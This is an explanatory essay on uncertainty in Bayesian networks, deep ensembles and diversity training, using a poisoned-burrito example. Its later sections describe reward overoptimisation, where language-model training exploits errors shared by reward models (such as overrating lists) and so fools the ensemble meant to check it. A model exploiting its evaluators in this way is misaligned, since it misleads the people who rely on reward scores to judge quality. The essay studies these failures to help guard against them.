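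The evidence on confidence is mixed. On ordinary pictures, the HMC network was slightly underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its confidence implied. For corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, Izmailov and colleagues measured the log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident errors, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The small Bayesian networks beat MAP on both measures on average, but the Bayesian networks' confidence didn't always fall enough to match their extra errors. On the strongest impulse noise and pixelation, some of the small networks did worse than MAP on both measures. The larger network in the HMC study had a slightly worse average log-likelihood than MAP at the strongest level of corruption.

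The full average was also not especially good at spotting unfamiliar pictures. In the HMC study, a network trained on CIFAR-10 separated familiar pictures from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.88, while two specialised detectors reached 0.97 and 0.99. On CIFAR-100 pictures, which are harder to tell from the familiar ones, it scored 0.86, about the same as one detector and slightly below the other.

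### The prior decides what happens off the data

When the data don't constrain a weight, its prior determines the prediction. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayesian networks are therefore not inherently good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In their simplest example, a learner has two hypotheses that disagree about every input. Once the data rule out one of them, the learner is certain of the other, however far an input lies from the data. The inference is correct, but the learner started with too few hypotheses for the remaining ones to disagree about new inputs.

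A Gaussian process with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel behaves in the way people often expect of Bayesian networks. A Gaussian process is a prior placed directly on functions, and this kernel assumes that only nearby inputs have similar outputs. After one exact observation, the remaining share of the prior variance at distance *r* is

$$1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$$

where ℓ is a length that the designer chooses. The share is 0 at the observation, 63% at a distance of ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ. But if a lethal dose of toxin moves a burrito by only a tenth of ℓ, the share is 1%, and the learner treats the poisoned burrito as familiar.

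Infinitely wide networks are also Gaussian processes, with a kernel that depends on the architecture. The kernel for ReLU networks doesn't act as a measure of distance, and its prior uncertainty varies across inputs. D'Angelo and Henning calculated the exact posterior for such a network trained on pairs of digits, and found that the network was much more certain about one picture of clothing than about one of the test digits. Because the calculation was exact, a better approximation of the posterior would not have helped. Networks with cosine units came close to the RBF kernel's behaviour on simple problems.

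The spread of the weight prior matters too. D'Angelo and Henning trained one architecture with two different spreads. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that a wide range of spreads gave similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The two findings are compatible because the training data have already narrowed the predictions on ordinary test inputs. A designer who tunes a prior on such inputs therefore learns little about its effect elsewhere.

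Researchers have tried to choose weight priors that produce a desired behaviour, such as that of the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning point out that these methods enforce the behaviour only within a region the designer specifies in advance, which is similar to training on unfamiliar examples. They also argue that good generalisation can conflict with uncertainty far from the data. On periodic data, a periodic prior had about half the test error of an RBF prior (0.014 versus 0.029), but it also gave confident predictions far outside the data, which are justified if the pattern continues there.

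Prior knowledge is most useful when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on at most 5,000 images. With 500 training digits, the entropy (spread) of the Bayesian network's averaged prediction separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 83%, against 52% for an ordinary network. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian network, because Raina and Schmah tuned its prior, while the ordinary network approximated a maximum-likelihood fit, with no prior. For CIFAR-10, they started both networks from weights trained on a much larger image collection, and the advantage nearly vanished. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 91.1% for the Bayesian network and 90.8% for the ordinary one.

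They also tested mutual information, which measures only the disagreement between weight settings. If every setting assigns "burrito" a probability of 50%, the averaged prediction is very uncertain but the mutual information is zero. On pictures of textures, mutual information had an AUROC of 56%, little better than guessing, while the entropy of the averaged prediction had 97%. The prior kept the weights close to their starting values, which may have left the settings too similar to produce much disagreement.

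The choice of prior is still "under-examined", according to a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. One prior designed for changed inputs shows how much depends on what the designer wants. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed EmpCov, which gives the first layer's weights a narrow prior in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. If the inputs have variance *v* in some direction, the prior variance of the weights in that direction is

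$$\alpha v + \varepsilon$$

where α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. The weights on dead pixels then stay close to zero in every sample. The prior made HMC networks more accurate on most corruptions, especially noise, though they still lost to MAP on some, such as changes of contrast.

EmpCov would remove the burrito classifier's caution about poison, because the toxin reading never varied in training and its weight would therefore have a variance of only ε. If ε is 0.0001, the poisoned burrito's probability rises from 65% back to 98%. A wide prior lowers the network's confidence when it encounters the toxin or any harmless novelty, while a narrow one makes it ignore them all. To separate the two, the designer could give the toxin's weight a negative mean. With a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the poisoned burrito's probability is 28%, but the designer has to know in advance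 that this sensor detects something harmful.

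## Ensembles: disagreement as a warning and under optimisation

A Bayesian neural network is cautious about an unfamiliar toxin only if someone chooses a suitable prior for its weights. A deep ensemble is an easier way to get varied hypotheses. Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights, then average the predictions or check how much they differ. If the networks disagree about an input, that is a reason to be suspicious of it, and a system searching for the best burrito could look for one that all the networks accept. Both uses depend on the networks having learned different rules.

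### Five networks instead of a posterior

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the usual recipe. Each network trains on the whole dataset, with its own starting weights and its own random order of examples. They recommend five networks by default and take the plain average of the predictions:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{p_1(x) + p_2(x) + \dots + p_M(x)}{M}$$

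Training each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the predictions worse. The variety among the networks therefore has to come from the random starts and the order of the examples.

The formula looks like a Bayesian mixture with equal weights, but people disagree about how closely. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is true and gradually settles on it, while an ensemble keeps combining its members. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that an ensemble does perform exact Bayesian averaging if the learner may choose its prior after seeing the data. But such a prior puts all its weight on the trained networks, so if none of them has learned that poison matters, the hypothesis "not poisonous" has a prior of zero.

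An ensemble's caution can be accidental, as with the toxin sensor that always read zero in training. Training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so a weight on an input of zero never moves from its random starting value. For example, five linear classifiers might all give an ordinary burrito a score of 4, or a probability of 98%, but have sensor weights that started at 0.8, 0.3, −0.1, −0.5 and −1.1. When the sensor reads 10, their probabilities range from nearly 100% down to 0.1%, and the average is 64%. This is a useful warning, but it depends on details that engineers choose for other reasons. If the starting weights are a tenth as large, the average is 97.5%. A penalty on large weights shrinks all five sensor weights to zero, which returns the average to the MAP classifier's 98%.

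### Two kinds of uncertainty

An average of 50% can mean that every network is unsure or that confident networks contradict each other. The mutual information that Raina and Schmah tested separates the two. For an ensemble, it is the entropy of the members' average minus their average entropy:

$$\text{disagreement} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

Entropy *H* is measured in bits. It is 1 for a 50% chance and 0 for certainty. Here are three objects and two models:

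| Object | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar mushroom | 99% | 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Poison that neither model detects | 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The difference estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that more data would not remove. The third row is the dangerous one, because the formula gives zero disagreement both when the models agree on the right answer and when they share a mistake.

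Another approach records only the lowest and highest probability that any member gives, which treats the members as a small credible set. With two labels, the gap between those probabilities measures the disagreement. If four members give a 99% probability that a burrito belongs to the class and one gives 1%, the gap is 0.98, as large as with an even split, while the entropy measure falls to 0.65 bits. The gap therefore reflects a lone dissenter more strongly, but one badly trained member can also widen it. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on identical sets of predictions, with six kinds of underlying model. Neither was consistently better, and the result often depended on which formula turned the set or the average into a single number.

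### Whether an ensemble beats one larger network

Ensembles usually disagree more on unfamiliar pictures. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether engineers can learn anything from this disagreement that they couldn't learn from a single network. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on newly collected pictures of the same classes and on corrupted pictures. For each picture, they split the ensemble's uncertainty into the disagreement among its members and their average uncertainty.

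Individual networks were also less certain about the unfamiliar pictures. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar pictures on which single networks were equally uncertain, the ensemble members disagreed almost equally on both. In a separate calculation, they show that the hypotheses weighed by an exact Bayesian learner would disagree more on the unfamiliar pictures. They conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a posterior, and advise caution in reading their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

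Similarly, among single networks, accuracy on the original test pictures largely predicts accuracy on the changed ones, and the ensembles fit the same relationship. Ensembles that mixed different architectures fit it too. In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks and one larger network had practically the same squared error, 0.084 on familiar pictures and 0.210 on newly collected ones. They also improved on a single small network for much the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar pictures and 0.76 on new ones.

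Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a simple and reliable way to improve a network, especially since training one larger network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. Their tests kept the same classes, so they are better evidence of how ensembles handle a burrito in bad light than of how they handle one containing ricin. But the results do undermine the idea that five networks make independent predictions.

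### When the members stop disagreeing

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives a reason to expect less disagreement in bigger models, even though they might seem to have more room for different hypotheses. If several groups of networks each output only their own average, those averages approach the same number as the groups grow. The disagreement between groups therefore approaches zero, however much the networks inside each group differ.

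Suppose half of all trained networks accept some strange burrito at 99% and half reject it at 1%. Single networks disagree by 0.92 bits, but averages of 100 networks all lie near 50% and disagree by only about 0.007 bits. The average prediction remains at 50%, so a system with a strict threshold on probability would still reject the burrito. A system that raises an alarm only when its models disagree would detect almost no disagreement between these averages.

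Kirsch tested this by sorting 24 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, into groups of different sizes. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on pictures of house numbers, and their disagreement gradually became less useful for telling these from familiar pictures. He suspects that wide networks do something similar internally, because each layer averages over many units. In a test on networks trained on handwritten digits, ensembles of wider networks did disagree less, with about the same accuracy, but their disagreement separated digits from clothing slightly better than that of narrower networks. The ranking of inputs held even though the amount of disagreement fell, so a warning threshold set for narrow networks would be too high for wide ones.

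Kirsch also recovered some of the hidden variety by extracting ten smaller networks from a single wide one, using masks that kept different subsets of its weights. The smaller networks disagreed almost as much as a full ensemble. This fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, and he allows that something else may cause the collapse in wide networks.

The architecture can also make ensemble members agree. Graph neural networks process graphs, which are networks of connected points such as molecules or road maps. Each point repeatedly combines its own data with its neighbours'. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested five-member ensembles on eight datasets. In work on images, an ensemble typically gives the right answers about 20% more likelihood than a single network. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification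 and typically about 5% for predicting numbers. It stayed small when the test data differed from the training data.

On one task, predicting traffic speeds on a road network, the ensemble was so overconfident that it scored worse than a baseline that gave the same bell curve for every road (a negative log-likelihood of 2.39 against 1.37, where lower is better). A Bayesian version of the graph network scored 1.32, slightly better than the baseline. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into one network, the resulting network generally did worse than a single member. The members had evidently reached different weights that compute nearly the same function.

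Their explanation starts from the labelled points, where every member fits the data and so all of them agree. Combining data from neighbours makes predictions change gradually from point to point, so the members have little room to move apart before the next labelled point. If they fit the labels exactly, the total variance between them is at most

$$\frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where ρ is the average roughness of the members' predictions across the graph, *E*_min is the least roughness that any fit to the labels needs, and λ is small if some points have poor connections to the labelled ones. Smoothness limits disagreement whether or not the true answer is smooth. If one road has an unusual speed limit and nobody has measured it, the members can all be wrong about it together.

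Ensembles that share most of their parts can collapse even further. A last-layer ensemble saves computation by training many final layers on top of a single network. Gillis and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, added a penalty for correlated activity in the members. In one test, the variance between predictions rose from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.022 for a full ensemble. Detection of unfamiliar pictures improved much less. On two stronger networks, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.892 to 0.912 and from 0.922 to 0.946. Members can disagree much more without disagreeing in ways that help to detect unfamiliar pictures, and no final layer can use a feature that the shared network has discarded.

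### What a good disagreement score should find

Most tests of epistemic uncertainty check whether it can pick out unfamiliar inputs, but a burrito maker needs to know where its classifier makes errors that more knowledge would fix. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They call it regret, the extra error a model makes compared with the best possible predictor, and estimated it using pictures that many people had labelled, including 10,000 from CIFAR-10 with about fifty labels each.

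They ranked fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, by how well they found high-regret pictures and by how well they detected unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10 the two rankings were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 when the unfamiliar pictures were similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different. When the task was to estimate age from photographs of faces, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. They also ranked the methods by how well they chose which pictures people should label next, and this ranking was also only weakly related to the one for regret.

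Paplhám and colleagues show that such differences would remain even with perfect information. The best detector of unfamiliar inputs is a ratio of densities, which doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right. The best choice of what to label depends on how much the label would improve the classifier on other inputs. Choosing inputs to label by their true regret was often little better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. So a good score on a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence that an ensemble would flag a poisoned burrito. The regret scores aren't direct evidence either, because they come from ordinary test pictures.

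### Making the members disagree

If random starts don't produce the hypotheses that matter, a designer can train for them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use a method called DivDis, which needs unlabelled examples of the new inputs. One network has several output heads, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \text{error}_i + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} I(h_i, h_j)$$

plus an optional term that stops a head from giving one answer to everything. The errors concern the labelled data. The second sum concerns the unlabelled data, and *I* is the mutual information between two heads' answers, which is zero if one head's answer gives no clue to the other's. Simply rewarding opposite answers could produce a head that uses the same feature as its partner and reverses the result. After training, a person labels a few inputs on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the most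 accurate head.

The DivDis bird test shows how little the networks in an ordinary ensemble may differ. In the training pictures, every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land, so a classifier could ignore the birds and use only the background. The unlabelled pictures included the other combinations. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble of two networks was right 34.8% of the time, and using labels to select the better network raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis reached 82.4%. Both ordinary networks had apparently learned much the same rule about backgrounds, so choosing between them couldn't provide a rule based on the birds.

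DivDis also helped with a naturally occurring shift. On tissue images from a hospital not in the training data, it detected tumours with 90.4% accuracy, while the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data reached 86.7%. It did less well on a set of celebrity faces, where its accuracy was 55% on the group it classified least accurately. Other methods reached up to 81% on this measure when researchers tuned them with group labels, but without those labels they did worse than DivDis.

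Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the members one after another with a method called D-BAT. The first learns normally. The second has to fit the same labels and also pays a penalty on each unlabelled input:

$$-\ln\big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big]$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities that the input is positive. If the first model gives an unlabelled burrito 98% and the second agrees, the penalty is 3.2. If the second gives it 2% instead, the penalty is 0.04. A burrito maker could therefore learn a rule about poison without anyone identifying or labelling the poisoned burritos, as long as some of the unlabelled burritos are poisoned and the sensors register the poison.

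When digits had colours that matched their labels during training but were random at test time, a normal network was right 12% of the time and the better of two D-BAT models was right 90%. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on pictures of other things. Normal ensembles were often more than 90% confident about these, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70%, with slightly lower accuracy on familiar pictures (91.2% instead of 92%). The unlabelled data were the other five CIFAR-10 classes, so the designers had supplied a fairly good sample of unfamiliar pictures.

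D-BAT does worse when the unlabelled data are less relevant. In one experiment, each image joined a digit to a picture of a car or truck, and both halves predicted the label in training. When the unlabelled images were of the same kind as the test images, D-BAT classified 73% of test images correctly by the vehicle. When they had frogs, cats and other things in place of the vehicles, accuracy was 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The second model can also disagree with the first without learning any new feature. If the unlabelled inputs are easy to recognise as a group, it can copy the first model on familiar inputs and contradict it on all the others. In the burrito example, it would then reject any unfamiliar ingredient, whether beans or ricin.

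*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that neither method is best for all unlabelled data. In an example from Lee's paper, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. If the unlabelled pictures contain every combination equally often, an animal classifier and a background classifier agree half the time and are statistically independent, which is what DivDis rewards. If the unlabelled pictures contain only cows on sand and camels on grass, the two classifiers always disagree, which is what D-BAT rewards. But each classifier's answer then determines the other's, so DivDis pushes the heads away from the right pair of rules. The designer therefore has to know something about the unlabelled data to choose between the methods.

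Stuart Armstrong, whose benchmark of happy and sad faces poses the same problem, reached a similar view of unlabelled data. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he describes images of one digit above another, where both are zeros or both are ones. People see two possible rules for the label, one based on the top digit and one on the bottom. A program could predict the label from any curve of either digit, so it has hundreds of possible rules. New images with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ. Images that mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another would suggest different rules. The learner can therefore use unlabelled data to decide which distinctions to take seriously, but it can't discover distinctions that never appear in those data.

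Armstrong hopes that the method can also distinguish a thing from images of it. A system that learns from videos of happy people may rank the rule "videos like these" highest, because it fits the data perfectly. He expects "happy people" to be a less likely rule, but one that a system with a good model of the world can still find easily, because happy people explain the videos far better than stock prices do. He says he strongly believes this but has not proved it, and he thinks experiments will settle more than theory.

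### Scores for a search to raise

The ensembles discussed so far only score the inputs they are given. Developers of language models also use ensembles as an optimisation target. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and further training makes the language model favour answers with high predicted ratings. If this training goes too far, the predicted rating keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

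With several reward models, the search can maximise their mean, their minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar r(x) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(r_m(x) - \bar r(x)\big)^2$$

The table compares three answers, with λ at 0.5:

| Answer | Five ratings | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Strange | 3, 11, 12, 12, 12 | 10 | 3 | 3.8 |
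| Exploits a shared error | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The mean ranks the strange answer above the ordinary one, and the other two rules do the reverse. With λ below 0.25, however, the penalty rule also ranks the strange answer higher. All three rules select the last answer if the search finds it.

In 2023 Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, so they could check the real quality of any answer. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, with a quarter of the labels reversed in some runs, and combined them in ensembles of five. When the system generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the minimum and the penalised mean practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved final quality by up to 70%. When the scores instead guided further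 training of the language model, both rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original model prevented it.

Later that year, *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported a less favourable result. Their reward models performed about equally well on familiar data but gave very different ratings to the answers the language model produced after training. Combining several reward models helped, especially when they had been trained separately from the start rather than only in the final stage. But some errors remained in every ensemble. The reward models for a helpful assistant all overrated answers in the form of lists, so the language model wrote more and more lists.

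These findings fit together if each reward model's error has two parts, one of its own and one that it shares with the other models. Suppose we pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good answers, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the shared errors 0.5. With a single model, the chosen answer looks 3.6 points better than it is, on average. Averaging the scores of five models lowers this to 2.2, and averaging infinitely many still leaves 1.6, because adding models reduces only the individual part of the error. In Coste's experiment, the large model defined what counted as good, so a bias shared by human raters could not show up as an error.

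By the same arithmetic, if the models' own errors are equally large for every answer, the minimum of five ratings is noisier than the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 0.45. The minimum is worth using when errors are much larger on strange answers than on ordinary ones, because the lowest rating then drops furthest on the strange answers. A credible set is also more useful than an average in this situation. But the exact guarantees for credible sets hold only if the set contains the true hypothesis, and nobody knows whether five reward models include it.

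Research from 2024 to 2026 on collapsing disagreement gives a further reason for doubt, though it mostly concerns classifiers rather than reward models under search. If the ratings in the table moved halfway towards their averages, as they might in larger models that disagree less, the means would stay the same. But with the penalty, the strange answer would now score 8.5 and the ordinary one 6.95, so the penalised search would pick the strange answer. Using the minimum rating instead, both would score 6.5. A developer who tuned λ on small models and kept it for larger ones would therefore lose the protection. Last-layer ensembles, which are attractive for large reward models because they need so little compute, are especially prone to this.

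### Teaching the model to distrust the search

Engineers who design proteins or materials face a version of the burrito maker's problem. They have a fixed record of earlier designs and measurements, and they want a better design before they can afford to test it. If they train a network on the record and search for the design with the highest predicted performance, they tend to find one whose performance the network overestimates.

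Conservative objective models, which Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, deal with this without an ensemble. During training, the program repeatedly searches for designs that the current network rates highly. It then adjusts the network to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f(x)]\big)$$

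where *f(x)* is the predicted quality and *y* the measured one. The first term fits the record. The second lowers the predictions for designs that the search has found and raises them for real ones, and α sets how strongly. Nobody has to label the new designs, because the method treats a high score outside the record as suspect by default. Trabucco and colleagues reported better designs than several earlier methods found, on tasks that included proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials.

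In the freshness example, the search during training would move beyond 8, and the extra term would lower the scores there until the highest-scoring burrito was close to the familiar range. The network has to be flexible enough to represent such a peak. If *f* is a straight line, the extra term can only flatten it, and the freshest object keeps the highest score until the line is level. The method therefore faces the same difficulty Yudkowsky raised, because it can't be cautious about excess freshness unless it can express the rule "too fresh".

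With a flexible enough network, the method has an advantage over an ensemble because it corrects an error that every member would share, provided that the search exploits the error during training. But it also lowers the scores of good new designs along with the bad ones, so a large α keeps the search near the record. Poison is harder to correct for. If the network ignores the toxin, adding it does not raise a burrito's score, so the search does not add it and training never lowers the score of a poisoned burrito. A later search for the cheapest burrito with an acceptable score may then find a poisoned one.
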